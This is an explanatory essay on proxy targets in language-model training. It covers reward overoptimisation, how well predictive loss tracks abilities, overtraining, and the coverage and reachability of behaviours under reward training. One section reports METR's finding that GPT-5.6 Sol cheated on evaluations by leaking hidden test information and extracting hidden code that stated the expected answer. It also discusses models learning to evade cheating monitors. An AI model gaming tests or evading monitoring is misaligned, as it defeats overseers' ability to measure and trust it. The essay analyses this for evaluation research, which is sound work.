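The most obvious remedy is to correct a known bias, but the results so far are discouraging. In the 2024 experiments on direct preference optimisation and its relatives, a correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) claims more generally that mitigating one bias redirects the pressure toward others. If so, developers should judge a correction by the target's value after training, since removing one bias is weak evidence that the target has improved.

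### When the measure itself separates from the target

Overoptimisation also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability at software work by its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

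In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously run with the same software setup (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

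Counting these attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but it removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the same attempts are scored.

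None of the three rules accurately measures the target, the length of task the model can complete as intended. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting cheating as success credits it with work it did not do. METR considers none of the figures robust, and the largest is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

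In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, reading the expected answer out of hidden code is metric manipulation, a causal effect. It is also adversarial if the model was pursuing a high score as a goal, which we can't determine from the scores alone. METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

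METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough to detect. However, developers who train until they detect no cheating are selecting for the absence of detected cheating, which is only a proxy for the absence of cheating. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade the monitoring.

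## Predictive loss as the proxy

Base models acquire programming ability and factual knowledge by reducing predictive loss, even though nobody designed that loss to track either one. Unit tests and reward models differ in that developers build them to track a target. How much a lower loss improves a given target property depends on the training text, the task and what developers do with the model afterwards.

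### Why predicting text teaches other things

Suppose a Python file contains the line "assert sum([2, 3, 5]) == 10". A model that has learned only that a small number usually comes last might give "10" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91 nats. A model that can add might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05 nats. The training objective has no term for addition, but any change to the parameters that improves the model's addition reduces its loss on lines like this one, so gradient descent moves the parameters that way. Better reasoning likewise reduces the loss on the murderer's name near the end of a detective story or on the last line of a proof.

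Prediction also pushes a model to infer things that aren't written in the text. Suppose half the files in a corpus come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 2% of their lines, and half from careless ones, who put a bug in 20%. A model that ignores the author expects a bug in 11% of lines. After ten clean lines, the probability that the author is careful has risen to 88%, and the best estimate of the chance of a bug in the next line is 4%. To get there, the model has to estimate how careful the author is, although no label in the data records it. It also has to distinguish buggy lines from clean ones, but it will still write both in the proportions that the author would.

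Theorists have made parts of this argument precise for simplified text. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes several such results. One, by Saunshi and colleagues, assumes that a linear function of the true next-word probabilities solves the task. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "Overall, the film was" to the end and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "awful" as the next word. A model with a low enough loss has nearly the right probabilities, so it can do the classification too. Another result, by Wei and colleagues, covers text in which a hidden state changes from word to word and influences each word. These theorems show that good prediction can be enough for a task when their assumptions hold, but they don't establish that real text and tasks meet those assumptions.

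The other advantage of prediction is the amount of feedback it provides. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. If the token that follows had a probability of p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1. For every other token, the derivative is that token's probability. At p = 0.25, gradient descent pushes the correct token's score up with a weight of 0.75 and the others down with weights that add up to 0.75.

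A 500-token program gives 500 corrections of this kind, while a pass-or-fail test of it gives one result, which carries at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information. A model with random parameters would almost never write a program that passes, so all its attempts would score the same and reward alone could not start its training. Prediction can start it because the model learns from programs that people have already written.

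### A small share of a large average

The loss counts every token equally, and most tokens have little to do with any one ability. If an ability lowers the loss by s nats on each token where it matters, and it matters on a fraction f of tokens, it lowers the average loss by f × s. A skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0002 nats. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and common words could lower the average by 0.01 nats per token, which is 50 times as much. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss when only one has the skill, and the one without it may have the lower loss.

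Training can still teach such a skill. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, one token in 10,000 comes to 590 million tokens, each of which pushes the parameters in the useful direction. But the average loss is a poor way to check whether the model has learned the skill.

Even when the loss on the relevant tokens falls smoothly, success at the task may not rise smoothly. If a task has exactly one correct answer of n tokens, and the model has an average loss of L nats on those tokens, it writes the whole answer correctly with probability

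P(correct answer) = exp(−n × L)

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token in nats | Perfect 10-token answer | Perfect 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

Raising the model's probability of each correct token from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the loss per token but barely changes its success rate on 100-token answers. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the loss by less, about 0.04 nats per token, but increases the success rate from almost zero to more than one in three. A developer tracking only the task score would see almost no progress for a long time, then a sudden improvement. The improvement is less sudden on real tasks because they usually have more than one acceptable answer and allow some errors.

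### How often the loss predicts the task score

If the relation were regular, developers could measure it on small models and read off what a large one will do. In the best case, the task score is a straight-line function of some simple transformation of the loss, for example

task score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

with a, b and c fitted to the small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by going back to the results of a well-known 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported predictable scaling. They sorted its 46 tasks by the shape of the relation. Only 18, or 39%, followed the formula closely.

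The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, the score rose and then fell, or fell throughout, as the loss improved. Others showed no trend or a noisy one. The rest showed breakthroughs, where the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, as in the table above. Changing the metric, for instance to give credit for each correct token, can remove some breakthroughs, but Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which others persist.

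The tasks came from established collections, so the failures are not limited to unusual cases. Still, the 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one family of models, and some of the irregularity comes from how researchers measure performance. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both the 2024 study and a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and found three whose trends differed noticeably. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in the 2025 results but rose and fell in the 2024 results, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend across the wide range of losses in the 2024 models, but the range in the 2025 models was too narrow to show one.

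The text used to measure loss also matters. Some models were trained on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and others on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. When loss is measured on held-out C4 text, both groups fall on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. When the same models' loss is measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seem far better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 text to code reverses which training corpus looks better. This is probably because training on a corpus with more code lowers a model's loss on code without helping much with everyday situations.

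Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, is the extreme case, and it drew most attention in 2022 and 2023. McKenzie and colleagues ran a prize for tasks that showed it and identified eleven. In one, the model is told to produce a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A better predictor of ordinary text is more likely to finish with "fonder". Wei and colleagues then tested the eleven tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as the largest models in the prize. As the models grew, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose on one. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong direction for most of the tasks.

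### The corpus sets the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each way of training a model, they plotted its loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points followed a shifted power law:

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

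E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on that corpus could reach on the text, E₂ is the lowest they could reach on the task, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The researchers then changed one feature of training, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve.

Changing the training corpus shifted the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually shifted it slightly. Changing the model size, the length of text the model can use at once, the learning rate or its schedule had almost no effect. Even the architecture made little difference, although Llama is a transformer, in which each position can draw directly on every earlier one, and Mamba compresses the earlier text into a running state of fixed size. The table gives results for models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens.

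| Training corpus | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on correct answers, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational value, and The Pile combines text from many kinds of sources. The models trained on The Pile predict text best on average but do much worse than the FineWeb-Edu models on the tasks. Most of the gap comes from exam questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the loss of the Mamba models is 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu, 4.51 after The Pile and 5.04 after C4. On HellaSwag, the C4 model is slightly ahead of the other two. How good a corpus is depends on the target, and comparing losses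 across corpora can mislead even about average task performance.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, who asked whether the curve from loss to score has a simple shape that one can extend. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether different models trained on the same data share a curve, whatever its shape. Suppose a task score stays at chance until the loss falls to 2.6 and then rises sharply. Nobody could predict the rise from weaker models, but a Llama and a Mamba with equal losses might still have equal scores.

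The studies also measured different outcomes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the loss on the correct answer, while most benchmarks report accuracy, which also depends on the wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while its probability for a wrong one rises from 0.01 to 0.05, its loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, but it now picks the wrong one. In one example, Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as it did on other tasks. So the evidence for a shared curve is strongest when the outcome is itself a predictive loss.

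Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, nevertheless build on the stronger claim, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that if two models are trained on the same data and have equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss), they have equal abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities in advance. They adopt this as a working assumption, which lets them compare model designs by loss alone. That seems reasonable for choosing between designs on one corpus, but it doesn't help in choosing between corpora, and they say that research on data probably needs other techniques.

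### Equal losses, unequal models

Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the correspondence can fail even on identical data. They generated text from artificial sources, so they knew the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss. They then trained masked language models, which fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, until the loss was close to that minimum. They tested each model by linear probing, which means freezing the model and training only a linear classifier on its internal activations.

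On text from a randomly generated grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. An ordinary model with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204 and scored 49.2% on a task that asked for a hidden grammatical category. A second model of the same size, trained with an extra objective meant to worsen its performance on such tasks without changing its predictions, had a loss of 3.206 and scored 42.3%. A lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, scored 39.7%. Larger models also beat smaller ones of equal loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the source of the text.

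The difference lies in how a model arrives at its predictions. A model that works out the grammar has the grammatical categories among its activations, where a classifier can find them, while a table has only the answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues probably saw no such gaps between architectures because they tested what models predict and did not probe the activations. Their models were also still far from the lowest possible loss, and nobody had trained them to be bad at the tasks. Still, they mention two fairly ordinary methods as possible exceptions. One is growing a model layer by layer during training, which other researchers found to change how loss translates into accuracy. The other is using the same parameters to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

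Liu and colleagues proposed flatness as the missing quantity. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A standard measure of sharpness is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter, which in one comparison was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the spoiled one. They also proved that once the loss reaches its minimum, gradient descent with small random batches drifts toward flatter solutions.

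In chemistry, measuring flatness did not make downstream performance predictable. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained masked models on molecules written as strings, in a notation where ethanol is "CCO". The models had between 60,000 and 204 million parameters, and the training sets had between 0.7 and 42.4 billion tokens. The loss fell steadily with more parameters, data and computation. They then used the models to predict 36 properties of molecules, including physical quantities such as solubility and activity against HIV.

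Larger models generally did better. More data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, but little or not at all beyond that. With more computation, performance after fine-tuning on the task's own data levelled off early, and performance under linear probing tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, later checkpoints with a lower loss tended to do worse under probing. Sharpness fell throughout training and did not track these changes either.

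A plausible reason is that the strings for the molecules do not mention the properties. A string lists a molecule's atoms and bonds, and a model can complete it by learning the notation and common structures without learning what the molecule does in a cell. Predicting human text is different because people write about whether code works and whether a medicine helps. Unfamiliar molecules alone do not explain the result, because the models' loss also fell on the strings for the molecules in the tasks. The experiments on data and computation used a single small model with 4.87 million parameters, and these models are not next-token predictors, so the figures themselves are weak evidence about large language models.

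### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

A developer usually cares about the model after post-training, and a base model with a lower loss does not always give a better finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It roughly matched a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

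Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. To test it, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early on, the base model improves faster than its fragility grows, so the noisy model improves too. Later, the fragility grows faster and the noisy model gets worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.

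Springer and colleagues also derive this pattern for a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the parameters can then damage that feature. If the network has width d and the noise has standard deviation γ, the loss of the noisy network changes by at least (2dγ² − σ) × σ. When 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the clean network's loss by 0.04 and raises the noisy network's loss by at least 0.06. Further training therefore becomes harmful once only weak features are left to learn.

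In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace the fragility to the learning rate, which developers usually lower toward the end of pretraining. In simpler settings, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, so a lower rate permits a sharper model. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to a model's parameters and measuring the KL divergence between its predictions before and after. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run, sharpness stayed flat until the rate was lowered and then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

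This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and the learning rate is probably not the full explanation. In the controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. Longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, however, so the effects of learning rate and token count are hard to separate. Both results are compatible with the drift toward flatness that Liu and colleagues proved, because that drift begins only after the loss reaches its minimum, and pretraining on web text rarely gets that far.

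Lowering the learning rate for fine-tuning is a partial remedy. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several rates and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. The models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. But a low rate can prevent a model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues therefore picked the rate that worked best for each new task. With enough pretraining, models fine-tuned on Python code still came out worse at predicting ordinary text, but not at predicting code. Models fine-tuned on two classification tasks also came out worse at the tasks themselves.

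How much this matters for large models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The small model began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger model was trained on only about 430. If that ratio determines when the decline starts, which is a guess, Llama 3 8B came fairly close to the threshold with 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is far below it. Large models still gain a good deal from post-training, and the experiments did not cover reinforcement learning.

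### Tasks that next-token training learns slowly

Predicting from left to right works poorly for some targets. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the riddle has to think of it first, since it links shoes to spies. The paper turns this structure into a task with an invented family tree. Each training example names two siblings and then their parent. The model has to produce new triplets of the same kind and is scored on the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

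The efficient method is to choose a parent and then name two of its children. With m parents of n children each, a model needs to learn only m × n links. But in next-token training, both siblings are already visible when the model predicts the parent, so it quickly learns to look up the parent they share. After that, the loss doesn't teach it to choose a parent in advance. It has to learn directly which child can follow which, and there are about m × n² such pairs. For 10 parents with 100 children each, that means 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 links.

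Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with training in which the model predicts all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones. Adding this objective to the training of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its score nearly fivefold on two tasks that involve finding connections in a network, including the sibling task. It also raised scores on two tasks that involve constructing new patterns. The models trained only on the next token failed mostly by repeating their training data. Diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several steps, also scored up to five times higher than a next-token model of similar size.

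A model that minimized the loss would reproduce the right distribution over triplets, but training needs a lot of data to get there. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. The difficulty should largely disappear if the examples name the parent first, though three of their four tasks have no such convenient order. Nagarajan and colleagues also got more varied valid outputs while still using next-token training. They put a random, meaningless string before each training example and a new one before each request, and this helped even when the models always chose the most likely token.

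The tasks are deliberately tiny, and the experiments left out reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, which might let a model plan a riddle's punchline before writing the riddle. On news summaries, training larger models to predict several tokens at once made their output only slightly more varied at equal quality, and sometimes not noticeably. Small transformers gained little from this training even on the artificial tasks.

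### When a lower loss is good evidence of progress

When a team uses loss to predict which of two base models will write better code, the comparison is most reliable if both models were trained on the same corpus and measured on the same held-out text. If their tokenizers differ, the team should divide each model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

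Both models also need equally careful tuning, especially if they are small, because a lower loss may just mean that one was tuned better. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the usual decline of loss with size did not show up among models of 4 to 34 million parameters when only 4 combinations of training settings were tried at each size. It was clear with 64 combinations, but estimating it accurately took 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

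The team can get a much better proxy by measuring the loss on text where the target matters than by averaging it over all text. The skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average over all text by only 0.0002 nats. In a set of worked solutions, it might affect one token in 20 and so lower the average by 0.1 nats. Loss on correct answers is also useful while accuracy is still at chance, as in the choice of Olmo 3's data mix. However, it doesn't measure how probable the wrong answers are, and it can miss good solutions that differ from the reference, which is one reason coverage may predict success after further training better than loss does.

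A fitted curve is most reliable within the range of losses where someone has checked it against the target task. If the final model will be fine-tuned, the check has to include fine-tuning, with the learning rate chosen separately for each base model. Sagawa and Kojima recommend occasionally testing checkpoints on a small sample from the target task. This takes far less work than selecting on the target throughout, and it would have shown that the chemical models were getting worse while their loss was still falling.

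## What makes a target reachable

Two base models with the same predictive loss can differ in how much developers can achieve by post-training them, because the loss is an average and post-training often depends on rare outputs. Reachability is how readily developers can get a given model to produce a behaviour with a stated budget and kind of feedback. The budget may limit the number of answers they sample, the number of demonstrations they collect, or the KL divergence from the base model. A behaviour that is easily reachable within one of these budgets may be far outside another.

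### Three senses in which a model can do something

In the weakest sense, a model can produce any behaviour to which it gives a probability above zero, and that includes nearly everything. The softmax function turns a language model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so it never returns exactly zero. Even a model that chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens would write any particular 100-token program with probability 10^−500. Li and Liu therefore consider the support, meaning the set of outputs with nonzero probability, too weak a notion for analysing ability. The sampling program often narrows the support. One common setting draws only from the 50 most probable tokens at each position, so a text with a single token outside the top 50 never appears.

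A useful test of whether a behaviour is reachable is whether it turns up within the sampling budget. If one answer shows it with probability p, at least one of N independent answers shows it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 answers, this probability is practically 100% at p = 0.01, 63% at p = 0.001 and 0.1% at p = 0.000001. Best-of-N and reward training both need the behaviour to turn up within the budget, since they can only keep or reinforce what the model has written.

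A behaviour may also be close to the model in its parameters, meaning that a small adjustment to them would make it common even though it almost never occurs now. Suppose a model writes good Welsh but comments its programs in Welsh only once in a billion times, because nobody asks for it. Suppose it repairs a certain kind of fault, which takes a long chain of deductions, equally rarely. Sampling would find neither behaviour. A few demonstrations would probably be enough to get Welsh comments, because the model lacks only the tendency to use its Welsh there, whereas the same number of demonstrated repairs might teach it almost nothing. Demonstrations can exploit closeness in parameters because the model doesn't have to produce the examples itself.

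### The cost in divergence and the cost in samples

Let the base model show a behaviour with probability p. The most economical way to make it show the behaviour every time is to keep only the answers that do, in their old proportions. Each of these answers becomes 1/p times as probable, so the logarithm in the KL divergence equals ln(1/p) for every one of them, and

KL(conditioned model ‖ base model) = −ln p

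Suppose a base model shows a behaviour in a fraction p of its answers. The closest distribution that always shows the behaviour is the base model conditioned on it, which has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base model. Finding the behaviour by sampling takes 1/p answers on average. Lowering p from 0.01 to one in a million triples the divergence, from 4.6 to 13.8 nats, but multiplies the number of samples by 10,000, from 100 to a million. A target at a moderate divergence may therefore be impractical to reach with a method that has to find it by sampling.

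The objective with a KL penalty, average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model), has an exact solution. For each answer y,

trained probability of y = base probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Call this distribution q*. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into β × ln Z − β × KL(trained model ‖ q*). The first term is fixed, and the second is largest, at zero, when the trained model equals q*. The derivation assumes that the model can take on any distribution at all, which a real network can do only approximately.

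With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the solution multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and at β = 0.05 it is about 485 million.

| Base probability of success | Divergence to make it certain, in nats | Average samples to find it | Success at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Success at the optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
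| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 100,000,000 | 0.02% | 83% |

When a behaviour has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model, halving β raises its probability after training from 2.2% to 99.8%, with no change to the base model or the reward. Li and Liu note that such jumps can look like a new ability when training has only made a rare behaviour common.

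The formula gives the best distribution but not how to reach it. Suppose a training program draws answers in groups of eight, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The program would need about 125,000 groups, on average, to get one success. Until then it would have nothing to learn from, even though the optimum at β = 0.05 succeeds almost every time.

If p is the model's probability of success, the average update from a 0-or-1 reward is the derivative of p with respect to the parameters, and the average update from imitating the model's own successful answers is the derivative of ln p. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of ln p, so the two updates point in the same direction, but when p is one in a million the reward update is a million times smaller. A developer who has even a few successful answers from another source can train on them without waiting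 for the model to find its own, which is why demonstrations can bring out behaviours that reward never would.

### The coverage profile

A developer who plans to use best-of-N or a reward needs to know how often the base model makes good answers far too rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that measures this. Take a reference distribution over answers, such as the training text or a hypothetical expert at the task. Then

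Cov_N = the probability that (reference probability of an answer) / (model's probability of that answer) ≥ N

for a random prompt and an answer drawn from the reference distribution. Lower values are better. If Cov_100 is 0.05, then 5% of the time the reference gives an answer that the model makes at least 100 times rarer. The KL divergence of the model from the reference is the average logarithm of the same ratio, while the coverage profile describes the upper tail.

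A hypothetical test has ten equally common problems, each with one correct answer, which the reference always gives. Model A gives the correct answer half the time on nine problems and once in 10,000 times on the tenth. Model B gives it 20% of the time on all ten. Model A has the lower divergence, 1.55 nats against 1.61, and solves more problems with a single attempt, 45% against 20%. But its Cov_100 is 0.1, while model B's is zero. With 100 attempts per problem, model A solves about 90% of the problems and model B solves practically all of them. Model B is therefore the better choice for sampling many answers, or for training with a reward on them, despite its higher divergence.

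Chen and colleagues prove that with a good coverage profile, best-of-N can come close to the reference's average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any number M, if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the average reward of best-of-N is at most Cov_M + ε below the reference's. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 920 candidates are enough. The theorem assumes that best-of-N picks answers by their true reward, so it doesn't cover selection by a flawed proxy.

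They also call coverage necessary, but only in the sense that for every model, every reference and every N of 2 or more, there is some reward on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward for exactly those answers that are at least 2N times rarer under the model than under the reference. N attempts by the model then find one with at most half the probability that the reference does. The shortfall may be much smaller on a developer's actual reward. If a task accepts any correct answer, a model can neglect some ways of reaching it and do no worse. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of coverage for reasoning tasks, which looks at the probability of the final answer whatever the reasoning before it.

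### Why next-token training improves coverage

The loss gives a bound on coverage, but the bound is usually useless for long answers. For N above e (about 2.72), Cov_N is at most the KL divergence over whole answers divided by ln N − 1. A model that is off by 0.01 nats per token is off by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound then guarantees a Cov_N below one half only when N is more than a billion.

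The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* avoids this problem. Suppose a model gives 5% of its 10,000 training examples at most a hundredth of their true probability. Each of these 500 examples adds at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to its loss relative to the true distribution, for a total of at least 2,300 nats. To still fit the data best, the model would have to make up this difference on the other examples, and a wrong model very rarely fits data that much better than the distribution that produced them. A model with bad coverage is therefore unlikely to have the lowest loss. The resulting bound on Cov_N falls as the number of examples grows and does not explicitly depend on answer length. Part of the bound also shrinks as N increases.

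Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has some feature. A sample of 200 answers will contain no answer with that feature 82% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in such a sample gives the feature zero probability, so its divergence from the true distribution is infinite, but its coverage fails only on that one answer in 1,000.

The theorem assumes independent examples, training that finds the exact best fit, and a class of models that includes the true distribution. Real pretraining meets none of these conditions exactly. Chen and colleagues show that coverage can again get worse with length under ordinary one-pass gradient descent on a simple linear model, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. The training text must also cover the task. If it contains a correct answer 10% of the time, the model's rate of coverage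 failure can be ten times higher on the task than on the text.

The same researchers built a task in which loss and coverage diverge. A small transformer had to find a path through a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. In six layers only one node led onward, and in two layers both an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node did, so every graph had four valid paths. For each graph, the training data used only one of these paths. In 90% of the graphs, that path went through odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers, and in the other 10% it did the reverse. The prompt contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

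The model's divergence from the data fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage rose at first and peaked midway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. After that, the model improved on the common kind and lost coverage of the rare one. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart and gives each rule a probability of 50% has a divergence of 0.69 nats and solves 99.9% of graphs in ten attempts. If it shifts to 90% for the common kind's rule and 10% for the rare kind's, the divergence drops to 0.33 nats, but the model solves only 96.5% of graphs in ten attempts.

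In the experiment, divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence gave a worse model for repeated sampling than choosing by tournament. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other, measures the share of held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability, and selects the checkpoint whose largest such share is smallest. This needs only the models' own probabilities, whereas computing the coverage profile itself requires knowing the true distribution. The training data were a deliberately awkward mixture, so the experiment shows that the two measures can conflict but gives little evidence of how often they do in practice.

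### The base-model barrier

Chen and colleagues leave open the minimum that reinforcement learning requires of a base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, answer this for a simplified case. Policy gradient is the basic method of reward training, which makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward. In their model, only the final layer learns, and its input features stay fixed. Every prompt has exactly one correct answer of n tokens, with k options for each token, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. They also assume that some setting of the final layer's weights, scaled to length 1, scores every correct next token at least a margin γ above each alternative when the preceding tokens are correct.

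Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least α. A version of policy gradient can then bring the error down to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. (A reward query is one check of one answer.) The term 1/α arises because a failed attempt has a reward of zero and so changes nothing. A successful attempt has the same effect as a demonstration of the correct answer. The training program therefore spends about 1/α attempts to get by luck what a demonstration provides at once.

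If a base model does no better than chance on n tokens with k options each, α = k^−n. That is one in a million for six tokens with ten options each, and about one in 10^193 for 128 tokens with 32 options each. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call such prompts off-support, although α is not zero. Learning them takes exponential resources, which is the base-model barrier.

The error over all prompts depends on how the base model does on the prompts where it is weakest. On all but a fraction ε of prompts, the model's probability of answering correctly exceeds the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). To bring the total error below ε, developers need about 1/Q(ε) queries, again divided by γ². A model might have a success rate of 30% on most prompts and one in a trillion on 2% of them. Reward can then reduce its error to about 2% with few queries, but going much lower requires the model to find correct answers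 to the hardest prompts by luck.

Two lower bounds show that the barrier applies beyond one algorithm. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that for some tasks, no method using the same base model and only outcome checks can do substantially better. Pretraining cannot overcome the barrier in the worst case either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, no pretraining method can guarantee that Q(ε) is above chance. If there are many more examples than that, pretraining alone already reaches an error of about ε, which leaves little for outcome reward to improve.

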